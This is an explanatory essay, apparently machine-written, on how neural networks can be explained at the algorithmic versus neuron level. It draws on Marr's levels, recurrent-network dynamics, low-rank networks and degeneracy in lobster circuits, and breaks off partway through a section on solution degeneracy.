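# Algorithmic and neuron-level explanations of neural networks

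## What does it mean to explain a network by its algorithm?

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by numerical weights. Each unit holds a number, called its activity. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. Training adjusts the weights, which can number from thousands to many billions, until the network's outputs are close to the ones its designers want. The designers choose the training procedure, but they don't write the steps by which the trained network turns input into output. Anyone who wants to know those steps has to work them out afterwards, much as a neuroscientist does with a brain.

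One way to explain a network is to follow every unit and every weight. Another is to give a shorter account of what quantities the network keeps track of, how it updates them when new input arrives, and how it turns them into output, without specifying which units carry out these steps. Computational neuroscientists have produced many of these shorter accounts, mostly for small networks that perform the same tasks as laboratory animals. Researchers who study language models now produce them too.

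### Recurrent networks and population activity

Most of the evidence comes from *recurrent networks*, in which the state at each step depends on the previous state as well as on the new input, so that the network has a memory. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, write the update as

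hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here hₜ is the list of all the units' activities at step t, xₜ is the input at that step, and F is a nonlinear function whose weights come from training. In the simplest version, F multiplies the old activities by one table of weights and the new input by another, adds the two results, and applies a squashing function to each entry. More complex versions have gates, extra units that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. A linear readout, a weighted sum of the activities, gives the output.

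Such a network can usually hold information for longer than any single unit could. In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) used units whose activity fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, while one trial of the task lasted 500 milliseconds. Their networks still carried information across many trials, but only because training had shaped how the units drive one another.

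This is one reason to look at all the units together. In a network with 128 units, the activities at one moment are the coordinates of a point in a space with 128 axes. That point is the network's *population activity*, and it traces a path through the space as input arrives during a trial. Any weighted sum of the activities corresponds to a direction in the space, and its value is how far along that direction the point lies. A network can therefore hold a quantity, such as a running total, that no single unit holds. Neuroscientists treat brain recordings in the same way, though they record only a sample of the neurons. The sessions that Kim and colleagues analysed contain between 573 and 1,023 neurons from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

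### Networks that match behaviour

A *behaviour-matching model* is a network trained or fitted to give the same outputs on some task as an animal, a person or an ideal observer, which is a statistical model that makes the best possible use of the available information. Some researchers fit the network directly to recorded choices, while others train it to do the task well and then check that its choices resemble the animal's. Kim and colleagues took an approach between these two. Their monkeys chose between two options whose chances of reward swapped at some point, and earlier work had shown that a Bayesian model captured how the monkeys stuck with one option and then abruptly switched. They trained 40 networks on target choices derived from that model.

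Trained networks are attractive because an experimenter can read every activity and every weight, alter any of them, and run the identical trial again with one thing changed. In a monkey, the experimenter can record several hundred neurons and disturb some of them, rather coarsely. Purely behavioural models, such as the Bayesian one, are also easy to read, but they have no neurons and so don't predict what a recording should look like. A trained network gives both choices and activity to compare with the animal's.

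The resemblance has limits, which affect the kind of explanation one can hope for. The networks of Kim and colleagues contain only inhibitory units, kept active by a constant excitatory input from outside, while cortex also has excitatory neurons. Kim and colleagues left out excitatory units because training with both types over long blocks of trials ran out of memory on the graphics processor. Nobody could match such a network to a monkey's cortex unit by unit, so if the two have something in common beyond their choices, it has to be something like the variables they track and how they update them.

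### Marr's three levels

The vocabulary for this comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. In work published up to 1982, he argued that any information-processing system must be analyzed at three levels. The *computational* level concerns what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations it uses and the steps it applies to them. The *implementational* level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. All three levels describe the same system, so moving from one to another does not mean moving from a whole to its parts.

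A standard laboratory task makes the difference concrete. At each of 30 time steps a number eₜ arrives, which is a small constant drift plus random noise. A positive drift means "right", a negative one "left", and after the last step the subject must choose. (Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave their networks a task built on streams like this, with the running sum as the required output.)

At the computational level, a system that does this well computes the sign of the sum of all the eₜ. Suppose the drift is +m or −m with equal probability and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Then each sample shifts the log odds in favour of "right" by 2m·eₜ. After 30 samples the log odds are 2m times the sum, so the best choice depends only on the sign of the sum. With a drift of 0.2, a single sample has the correct sign about 58% of the time, and the sum of 30 samples does about 86% of the time.

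Readers of Marr often leave out his question of why a system computes the function it does. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that this question is the most distinctive part of his scheme, and that answering it means looking outside the system. Their example is a brainstem circuit that turns signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position. It computes an integral because an eye's position is the integral of its velocity, which is a fact about eyes and not about the circuit. Bechtel and Shagrir also distinguish Marr from the Bayesian modellers who cite him. Marr wanted the function that the system really computes, whereas a Bayesian model gives the function it *should* compute, on the assumption that the real system comes close. A network that matches an ideal observer, which is a Bayesian model of this kind,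 behaves near-optimally, but the match doesn't show what the network computes on inputs where nobody compared the two.

At the algorithmic level there are several ways to get the sign of a sum. Here are three:

- Keep one running total, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + eₜ, and choose "right" if it ends above zero.
- Keep two totals, one for the rightward evidence and one for the leftward, and choose the larger.
- Keep a count, add one for each positive sample, subtract one for each negative sample, and ignore their sizes.

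Counting the samples sometimes gives a different choice from adding them. After the samples 0.9, −0.2 and −0.3, the running total is 0.4, so the choice is "right", but the count is −1, so the choice is "left". Enough behavioural data would therefore identify a system that counts. A system that keeps one total and a system that keeps two make the same choice on every possible trial, because the difference between the two totals equals the single total. Telling them apart requires examining their internal states. A system with two totals also carries their sum, the amount of evidence seen in both directions combined, which a system with one total doesn't need.

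The implementational level describes units and weights, and it leaves much more freedom in how to build the integrator. The simplest integrator is a single unit that feeds its activity back to itself with a weight of 1 and adds the new sample. Two units can also integrate by swapping their activities at every step and adding the new sample to the first. On the samples above, their activities are (0.9, 0), then (−0.2, 0.9), then (0.6, −0.2). Neither unit looks like an accumulator, but their activities sum to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, which is the running total.

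The general case takes only a line of algebra, at least for a network without the squashing curve. Let the update be hₜ = W·hₜ₋₁ + b·eₜ, where W holds the weights among the units and b the weights from the input, and let the readout be s = w·h. Then

sₜ = w·W·hₜ₋₁ + (w·b)·eₜ

and this equals sₜ₋₁ + eₜ whenever w·W = w and w·b = 1. For a given readout in a network of 128 units, that makes 129 equations for 16,512 weights. All the remaining freedom goes into activity that the readout does not pick up, and this activity may die away, oscillate or do something more complicated. The count is only an illustration. Trained networks are nonlinear, and one whose hidden activity grew without limit would be useless. But it does show how two networks can follow the same rule for the variable that matters while their units, and most of their dynamics, have little in common.

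Even if the weights determine everything a network does, the algorithmic level can add what Bechtel and Shagrir call design principles, which are patterns of organisation that give the same result across many implementations. For instance, when X and Y inhibit each other, the pair can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input has fallen well below that strength. Modellers showed this for gene circuits over a broad range of parameter values, and the result does not depend on what X and Y are made of. Without such principles, we could explain a system only by simulating it in full, and we would have to start again for the next one. Bechtel and Shagrir think the parts still matter, because not every implementation meets the conditions under which a design works, and many features of real behaviour come from the details.

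### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

Both neuroscientists and interpretability researchers say they want *mechanistic* explanations, and they often mean different things by it.

In the philosophy of neuroscience, a mechanism consists of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they produce the phenomenon in question. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, takes this definition from the philosopher Stuart Glennan and connects it to Marr's levels. The computational level describes the phenomenon to be explained, and the mechanism that explains it must include both the algorithmic and implementational levels. Neither a list of neurons and synapses nor a model "that floats free from neural detail" is enough. Computer memory meets this standard because engineers can state the rules for reading and writing symbols at an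 address and point to the transistors that hold the symbols. Van Bree adds that the algorithm has to be the one the brain uses. A circuit that produces the same behaviour by other steps shows only how the brain might work, and most networks that match behaviour initially show no more than this.

In research on artificial networks, the word "mechanistic" has a shorter and messier history. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, who wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits inside image models from the then dominant method of highlighting the pixels that influenced an output. An early definition compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code, and a 2024 workshop described its subject as reverse engineering "the algorithms implemented by neural networks". On this view, the goal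 is to recover the algorithm, just as a programmer might recover source code without going on to describe the chip.

Usage has since broadened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings. Two are technical: research that identifies causal mechanisms between input and output, and any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural: work by a particular community, and all interpretability research. Some authors have moved back towards the philosophers' usage. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that requires a valid explanation to refer to real entities within the model, trace a continuous, step-by-step causal chain, and yield testable predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), is more permissive. It defines a mechanism as the organisation of a model's activations, of its representational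 units, *or* of the transformations applied to them, that together produce a behaviour.

The following three claims about a language model are adapted from *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). The first is that the model completes sentences grammatically. The second is that it does so by finding the subject, working out whether the subject is singular or plural, and choosing the verb to fit. The third is that particular neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Many interpretability researchers would call the second claim mechanistic if experiments on the model's internals supported it. Van Bree considers it half a mechanism until somebody connects it to a claim about neurons, such as the third. Whether the lack of such a claim is a fault in the explanation is a separate dispute.

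Here, a *neuron-level mechanism* is the particular units, weights and activities that carry out a computation in one network. An *algorithmic-level description* states which variables a system represents and the steps by which it updates them and turns them into output. For example, "It keeps a running total of the evidence and chooses by the total's sign" is an algorithmic-level description, and the pair of units that swap their activities is a neuron-level mechanism that carries it out.

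### One function, many systems

Two more terms describe how systems can match at one level but differ at another. *Degeneracy* means that structurally different systems can perform the same function, whether or not they go through the same steps.

*Multiple realisability* means that the same abstract description can be true of systems that differ at the level below. For example, different algorithms can compute the same function, and different hardware can run the same algorithm.

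He and colleagues use the example of a supermarket cash register, which adds up prices. It could represent them in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, each with its own steps for adding. The decimal steps could run on gears or silicon. A customer who sees only the total on the receipt cannot tell which number system or hardware the register uses.

Two networks that behave alike may share an algorithm and differ only in their units, or they may differ in their algorithm as well. This matters in practice because, as Barez and colleagues point out, one of two models with identical input–output behaviour may rely on features that generalise and the other on a brittle shortcut, and the difference shows only when conditions change. How much trained networks differ internally has to be measured.

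The linear integrators above share a description by construction, because their equations make each of them keep the same running total. Nobody imposes those equations on networks that learn their weights from examples. The claim that such networks share a description of their task-relevant computation, even when their neurons and dynamics differ, could therefore be false.

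## How can networks with different dynamics carry out the same algorithm?

The two equations that define the linear integrators are a special case of a general test that also applies to nonlinear networks and to any choice of variables.

### The condition for a valid description

Take a network with the update hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and suppose someone proposes that it works with a much shorter list of quantities, z. To be definite, the proposal needs a map p that computes z from the population activity h, a rule G that gives the new z from the old z and the new input, and a rule g that turns z into output. The description is valid if, for every state h that the network reaches and every input x that it receives there,

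p(F(h, x)) = G(p(h), x)

and the network's output at h equals g(p(h)).

The left-hand side runs the network for one step and then applies p to get the variables, while the right-hand side applies p first and then one step of the algorithm. If the two sides are always equal, the variables follow the algorithm for as long as the network runs, because each step starts where the last one ended. The requirement on the output means that two states with the same z must produce the same output, even if their individual units have different activities.

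An equivalent way to check a proposed map is to take two reachable states with the same z and give both the same input. If their z values then differ, no rule G can be right, because G would need two different values for the same arguments. So p may discard information about the network only if that information never affects the variables p keeps.

Two uninformative maps satisfy the equation for G. The first is p(h) = h, which keeps all the information in the state, so G is F. The second sends every state to the same number, but the requirement on the output rules it out for any network whose output varies.

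Mathematicians have studied this condition for decades, often calling it lumping. Horstmeyer and Atay (2016), in *Characterization of Exact Lumpability for Vector Fields on Smooth Manifolds*, prove that a continuous-time version is necessary and sufficient for smooth systems, and they trace the idea to work on Markov chains in the 1960s. *Factorization of Difference Equations by Semiconjugacy with Application to Non-autonomous Linear Equations* (2010) gives the version for discrete steps and allows the update to change from one step to the next, as a network's does when its input changes. *Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026) gives the criterion for random updates, which is that the total probability of moving to each value of z must depend only on the present value of z.

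The condition also limits what an outside observer can learn. Horstmeyer and Atay cite Coxson's observation that exact lumping is an extreme case of non-observability. Someone who knows the inputs and watches z learns no more about the network's initial state than the first value of z showed, however long they watch.

### Two networks that add

Suppose the algorithm keeps a running sum of its inputs, zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + xₜ. Both networks below represent z as the sum of two units, h₁ + h₂, and output that sum. They have no squashing function, and both units start at 0.

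Network A:
new h₁ = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.5x
new h₂ = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.5x

Network B:
new h₁ = 0.2h₁ + 0.7h₂ + x
new h₂ = 0.8h₁ + 0.3h₂

Adding the two lines for either network gives h₁, h₂ and x each a coefficient of 1, as the equations for a linear integrator require. The new total is therefore the old total plus the input, for any activities and any input. With inputs 1, 2 and −1, the networks behave as follows.

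| Step | Input | A: (h₁, h₂) | B: (h₁, h₂) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | (1.5, 1.5) | (2.2, 0.8) | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |

If the input then stays at zero, A remains at (1, 1). B moves through (1.4, 0.6), (0.7, 1.3) and (1.05, 0.95) and settles near (0.93, 1.07). A recording of only the first unit would show a flat line in A and a damped oscillation in B, although the output stays at 2 in both.

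A and B are different systems, not one system written in different coordinates. A linear change of coordinates preserves a matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales activity along certain directions. Both weight matrices have an eigenvalue of 1, which preserves the total, but the other eigenvalue is 0 in A and −0.5 in B. In both networks, this second eigenvalue belongs to the direction (1, −1), along which one unit gains what the other loses. A removes such a difference in one step, whereas B reverses and halves it at every step. A nonlinear change of coordinates can't turn one network into the other either. A sends both (2, 0) and (0, 2) to (1, 1), while B never sends two different states to the same one, and a one-to-one relabelling of states can't change that.

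The shared description still predicts how both networks respond to some disturbances. Add 1 to either unit in the middle of a trial, and every later output rises by 1. Add 1 to one unit and subtract 1 from the other, and the output doesn't change. (Causal abstraction makes this kind of matching under intervention part of its definition.)

If we silence unit 2 by holding its activity at zero, A's update becomes new h₁ = 0.5h₁ + 0.5x, so unit 1 keeps half of its value at each step. B's update becomes new h₁ = 0.2h₁ + x, so unit 1 keeps a fifth. Given the same three inputs, A now outputs 0.5, 1.25 and 0.125, and B outputs 1, 2.2 and −0.56. If a positive final output means "right" and a negative one means "left", the damaged A still chooses "right" and the damaged B chooses "left".

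One can't predict the effect of silencing a unit from zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + xₜ alone, because the effect depends on more than z. The states (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a total of 2, but without unit 2 their totals are 2 and 0. Silencing a unit also replaces F with a different function, so one has to check the condition again. Each damaged network still has a simple description as a leaky adder, but one needs the weights to calculate the size of the leak.

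### Nonlinear networks of low rank

Adding up the coefficients works because A and B are linear. With a squashing function, the total after a step usually depends on how the activity was divided among the units before the step. But in one family of nonlinear networks, a few variables satisfy the condition exactly. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) explains how these networks compute.

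The simplest members have recurrent weights of rank one. Two lists of N numbers, m and n, then determine all N² weights, and the weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N. Time is continuous in these models. Here hᵢ is the total input to unit i, and tanh(hᵢ) is its firing rate, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also include random weights, but without them each unit follows

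dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + mᵢ · (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(hⱼ) + bᵢ x(t)

The sum over j is the same for every unit. Each unit receives this one number from the rest of the network, scaled by its own mᵢ, plus the external input scaled by its own bᵢ. A network that starts at zero can therefore move only along the directions m and b, so that at every moment

hᵢ = κmᵢ + vbᵢ

for some pair of numbers κ and v. Substituting this into the equation for hᵢ and matching the terms in mᵢ and bᵢ gives

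dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(κmⱼ + vbⱼ)

dv/dt = −v + x(t)

The variable v is just a smoothed copy of the input, and it settles at x when the input is constant. That leaves one equation in one unknown, κ, however many units there are. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, show that the reduction is exact at any finite size and that a network of rank R has R variables like κ. (Latent circuits rest on a related requirement, that activity which starts in a chosen subspace stays there, as Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, explain.)

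The sum in the equation for κ is an average over units, and each unit enters it only through the three numbers mⱼ, nⱼ and bⱼ. In a large network, the average depends on the joint distribution of these triples and not on which unit has which triple. If we draw a new set of units from the same distribution, the individual weights will all be different, but κ will obey the same equation, apart from a sampling error that typically shrinks as 1/√N. The same is true of the output if it is a weighted average of the firing rates and the distribution includes the readout weights.

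If the triples follow a Gaussian distribution with zero means, and m and b are uncorrelated, the equations of Beiran and colleagues reduce to

dκ/dt = −κ + s · (c₁κ + c₂v)

where c₁ is the covariance of n with m, c₂ is the covariance of n with b, and s is the average slope of tanh across the units. The slope is 1 when the network is quiet and falls as the activity grows, at a rate that depends on the variances of m and b. A network of 1,000 units has a million recurrent weights, and they and the input weights affect κ through four numbers.

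The covariance c₂ determines how much of the input reaches κ, and the covariance c₁ determines how long κ holds it. For small activities, κ decays with a time constant 1/(1 − c₁) times that of a single unit. With c₁ = 0.98, a network of units that fade in 20 milliseconds, like those of Kim and colleagues, would hold an input for about a second. When c₁ exceeds 1, the network has two stable states without input, so it can store a choice between two options.

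Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this understanding to build networks by hand. In one task, the network had to respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B, each of which was a random pattern of input across the units. They set n equal to the pattern for A and m equal to the readout weights. Stimulus A then drives κ, which drives the output. Stimulus B leaves κ near zero because its pattern is almost uncorrelated with n. Individual units respond strongly and in varied ways to both stimuli, so the rule wouldn't be obvious from recordings of a few units. If the random patterns were drawn again, different units would carry out the same computation.

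The dynamics depend on more than the distribution's covariances. Beiran and colleagues show that a network whose units all come from a single Gaussian population has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. With enough populations, each with its own means and covariances, a network of rank R that receives constant input can approximate any R-variable dynamical system over a bounded range. Roughly, the distribution determines how the variables evolve, once the rank has set their number.

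Most networks are not exactly low-rank, so the description is at best approximate for them. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic include random weights, which push individual units away from the values that κ predicts. The readout averages out most of these deviations, but if the random weights are much stronger than the structured ones, κ vanishes and chaotic fluctuations dominate. *Relating local connectivity and global dynamics in recurrent excitatory-inhibitory networks* derives a Gaussian low-rank approximation for networks defined by their local connections. The derivation fails when a few connections are very strong or when the weights have a heavy-tailed distribution, as experiments often find.

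*For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini, 1993) proves that, under weak assumptions, two continuous-time nonlinear networks with identical input-output behavior must have the same number of neurons and, apart from reversals of sign, the same weights. Nonlinear networks that differ in other ways can therefore usually match each other only approximately. The theorem does not cover networks A and B, because they are linear. It also does not cover two large rank-one networks drawn from the same distribution, because their behavior matches closely but not perfectly.

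Some nonlinear networks are exceptions. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) describes weight changes that exactly preserve the whole mapping from input to output in one class of them. For example, if a unit passes on positive totals and outputs zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't affect any other unit. But this only changes the scale of that unit's activity. When typical nonlinear networks have really different dynamics, we should expect them to share an algorithm only approximately, or only for some inputs.

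### Equal behaviour without an equal algorithm

A network can output the correct running total without storing it. Suppose T units form a chain. At each step, the first unit takes the new input, every other unit takes the previous value of the one before it, and the last unit's previous value drops out. The output is the sum of all T units. With T = 3, the inputs 1, 2 and −1 give the outputs 1, 3 and 2, as in A and B. If the next input is 4, A and B output 6, but the chain outputs 5 because the 1 has dropped out.

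In the evidence task with 30 samples, a chain of 30 units would make the same choice as an integrator on every trial. Such a chain is a plausible model of memory. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) shows that networks can hold information by passing activity through a chain of states, and that some recurrent networks work this way too.

The chain's total changes by the new input minus whatever was in the last unit. As long as the last unit is empty, the total follows zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + xₜ, so on short trials the chain satisfies the condition as well as A does. On longer trials it fails the condition, because states with the same total can have different totals after the same input. For example, with the newest value first, the states (−1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, −1) both have a total of 2, but after an input of zero their totals are 1 and 3. A description that covers trials of every length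 has to list the last T inputs.

Any network whose output equals the running total at every step of the tested trials satisfies the condition on those trials, with the output itself as z. So on those trials the condition requires nothing beyond a perfect match in behaviour. It requires more only when researchers check it on states or inputs that the behavioural test left out.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) carried out such a check in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*. In one of their tasks, a network receives two pulses, Ready and Set, between 20 and 50 steps apart, and must produce its own pulse the same interval after Set. One trained network went through different regions of activity space before and after Set. Another used a single path for both intervals, effectively counting down from 50 after Ready until Set moved it back to an earlier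 point on the path. Both did the task well on the intervals used in training. When Set came later than in training, the second network's countdown ran out and it responded before Set arrived.

The same researchers also found cases closer to A and B. In another task, a network had to remember the size of one pulse and compare it with the size of a second. Some networks stored each first size as a different, nearly fixed point of activity. Others stored each first size as a different cycle that the activity kept repeating. The delay varied, so the second pulse could arrive at any phase of the cycle, and these networks still answered well. Over the training range, it is therefore reasonable to map a whole cycle to one remembered size and describe both kinds of network as "store the first size, then compare". With larger pulses and longer delays, the output of the cycling network began to oscillate,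 so the phase that this map discards mattered there.

### Which states, inputs and weights the description covers

Networks with different weights and dynamics can therefore follow the same algorithm. But whether two particular trained networks do so depends on the states they reach, the inputs they receive and whether their weights stay fixed.

Even in network A, whether a variable is valid depends on which states we consider. If the network starts at (0, 0), its two units always have equal activities, so h₁ alone is a valid variable that grows by half of each input. But if someone pushes the network to (2, 0), h₁ drops to 1 at the next step without any input, so the one-unit description is wrong. Descriptions of rank-one networks can fail in the same way. If a disturbance moves the activity out of the plane of m and b, the displacement alters the firing rates, and through them κ, until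 it fades.

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained agents to stop at a reward zone on a track, partly by adding up a varying speed signal to estimate their location. They split an agent's recurrent weights into rank-one parts and ordered these by strength. The five strongest parts were enough to earn more than 75% of the rewards at the training speeds, and the two strongest carried most of the information about location. But generalising to new speeds took more than 128 parts, and locating the reward accurately took more than 224.

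The many weak parts correct errors. When Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for a single step, the full network's estimate of location went wrong and recovered on the next step. When they cut the network down to its two strongest parts before the correction, the estimate didn't recover. A description built from those two parts therefore roughly fits the network under training conditions but leaves out what it needs for other speeds.

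Networks that respond identically to every input can still learn differently. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) studied linear rank-one networks, where four overlaps between the weight vectors determine every response to input. They built two networks with the same four overlaps but differences in other properties of the weights, such as the length of one of the vectors. The networks produced identical outputs, even with noise added to the input. When both were trained on the same task, their outputs diverged. One network's error plateaued before falling, while the other's had no plateau. This happened because each training update also depends on properties of the weights that don't affect current behaviour. Ger and Barak needed ten numbers to predict how the networks would learn, rather than the four that determine their responses.

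## How alike are networks trained on the same task?

Algebra can show that two networks with different weights could follow the same algorithm, but not how often trained networks do. Researchers have studied this by training hundreds or thousands of networks on one task and comparing them. Biologists had already faced the same problem when studying small circuits of real neurons.

### Degeneracy in biological circuits

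In 2001 Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that degeneracy is a general feature of living systems. In a degenerate system, parts that differ in structure may do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. In the genetic code, for instance, several triplets of bases specify the same amino acid. They distinguished degeneracy from redundancy, in which identical parts back each other up.

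The best-known example in neuroscience comes from crabs and lobsters, in which a small cluster of neurons drives stomach muscles. Three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order, and the sequence repeats about every one and a half seconds in lobsters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no connection to one strong enough to clamp the receiving neuron's voltage. Each neuron had five or six versions with different electrical properties. The combinations made 20,250,000 circuits.

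Of these, 4,047,375 (20%) produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. They accepted a model only if every feature lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, which left 452,516 models, or 2.2% of the original set.

The accepted circuits had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. The seventh, from the neuron that bursts second to the one that bursts third, was weak or absent in 99.9% of the circuits. The period also depended heavily on the version of the pacemaker neuron. Degeneracy was therefore uneven. A few parameters mattered a great deal, but many others could vary if something else compensated. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes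 in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* also finds this unevenness in 100 models of the same circuit with different parameters and similar outputs, where the rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own conductances.

A simulation like this shows that very different circuits *can* produce the rhythm, but it leaves open whether lobsters have them. Prinz and colleagues point to earlier measurements in which the conductances of the same identifiable neuron differed severalfold between animals. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question the conclusion. The 2.2% figure depends on the grid of values that Prinz and colleagues chose, so it isn't the chance that a lobster would develop a working circuit. Both lobster development and the training of an artificial network may favour some working circuits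 over others.

### Geometry and fixed points

Maheswaranathan and colleagues carried out the first large survey of trained recurrent networks. They tested every combination of four architectures (one simple, or "vanilla", and three with gates), two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each combination from 30 random starting points, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

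The networks were trained on three tasks. In the first, each of three input channels occasionally delivers a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network must keep outputting the value of the latest pulse on each channel. In the second, a constant input sets the frequency of a sine wave that the network must produce. In the third, *context-dependent integration*, two noisy streams arrive together, and a cue indicates which one the network must add up over time.

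The survey compared the networks in two ways. The first compares their *geometry*, the shape that population activity traces out, using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). Both networks receive the same inputs, and SVCCA keeps only the directions that carry most of the variance in each network's activity, typically about 95% of it. It then finds a weighted sum of the first network's activities and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs and time steps. It finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity of the two networks is the average of these correlations. Because the weights can take any value, it makes no difference if one network's activity is a rotated or stretched version of the other's.

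The second comparison is of *fixed points*, states in which the network stays when its input is constant, rather than shape. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for them numerically and included states that change only very slowly. In the pulse-memory task, a typical network has eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered signs. Unstable fixed points, which activity leaves along certain directions, lie between the stable ones and route the network from one memory to another when a pulse arrives. The researchers drew this as a graph with each fixed point as a node. They started the network close to each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went to get the probability of moving from each node to every other. Two networks have the same *topology* in this sense if these probabilities match.

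Geometry depended on how the network was built. In all three tasks, networks clustered by architecture and by activation function when SVCCA was used to measure the distances between them. The topology varied much less. In the pulse-memory task, the graphs were very similar for all architectures. In the sine-wave task, each commanded frequency had one fixed point, and the activity circled it at close to the right frequency. The arrangement of these points didn't vary systematically with architecture or activation function.

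The results for context-dependent integration were more mixed. Every type of network had an approximate *line attractor*, a line of nearly fixed points along which it can hold a continuous value such as a running total. But the graphs of these lines clustered by activation function, though not strongly by architecture. The vanilla networks kept the total along one direction of activity with an eigenvalue of 1, much as the linear integrators do, whereas the gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several directions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard this as the same strategy carried out in more dimensions, which seems fair if the strategy is described only in terms of the total.

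The researchers also fed the integration inputs to vanilla networks with random weights, which don't do the task. The SVCCA similarity between an untrained network and a trained one could be higher than the similarity between two trained networks with different activation functions. An SVCCA score therefore isn't good evidence of whether two networks share an algorithm.

Fixed-point graphs can be compared only between networks with the same number of fixed points, so in the pulse-memory task the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number. The discarded networks were less than 10% of the total, but they may well have been the ones that worked differently.

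### A handful of solutions

Turner and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained 400 vanilla networks on each of three tasks: the interval-reproduction and pulse-size comparison tasks described above, and a task of judging which of two intervals was longer. On each task, networks with identical training settings developed qualitatively different dynamics and responded differently to inputs outside the training range.

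Fixed points are of limited use in timing tasks because the network has to respond before its activity settles. Turner and colleagues therefore built a different kind of graph. They ran each network for a long time, delivered the task's pulses at various moments, and merged all states that had the same output and the same past and future under each possible input. Merging states this way comes close to applying the condition for a valid description, and it produces a small diagram of the network's algorithm.

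The 400 networks trained on each task produced only a few diagrams. In interval reproduction, four diagrams covered 93% of the networks. A handful of mechanisms therefore produced behaviour that looked very varied on unfamiliar inputs. Activity recorded on ordinary training trials predicted a network's type better than chance, but it didn't distinguish the two most common types, which differ only in what they do after responding. How common each type was depended on the architecture. One type never appeared among the 400 vanilla networks but was the most common among networks with a particular kind of gate, while other types appeared in every architecture.

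The smallest network that Turner and colleagues studied, which has two units and four weights, shows most clearly why the solutions fall into separate types. It starts at the state (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) ten time units later. They trained 10,000 copies from random weights. Some learned a stable fixed point near the target, some learned a loop that passes near it, and some passed the target at the right moment before decaying to zero. Some of these solutions form a continuous family, so one can gradually change the weights from one solution to another without hurting performance. Others are isolated, surrounded by weights that fail. A network's initial weights largely determine which solution it learns.

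The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Turner and colleagues also trained networks on context-dependent integration, one of the tasks in the earlier survey, and found that these networks differed only in degree. They conjecture that how much networks differ depends on when they must give an answer. The earlier tasks require an informative output at every step, whereas the timing and comparison tasks require one only at the end of the trial, so the network can do many different things before then.

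### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a more general rule in 2024, the *contravariance principle*. According to this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can do it, so the more alike any two successful networks should be. The principle matters for neuroscience because it would explain why networks trained on demanding tasks resemble brains even though nobody designed them to. But it isn't obviously true because, as Turner and colleagues remarked, a complex task might permit more strategies even though it puts more constraints on a network.

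In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the principle on 3,400 networks and four tasks: pulse memory, sine waves, comparing two pulses across a delay, and tracking position from speed and direction. They trained 50 networks per condition to the same low error and measured how much the networks differed at three levels.

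For behaviour, they made the trials or the delay twice as long as in training and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

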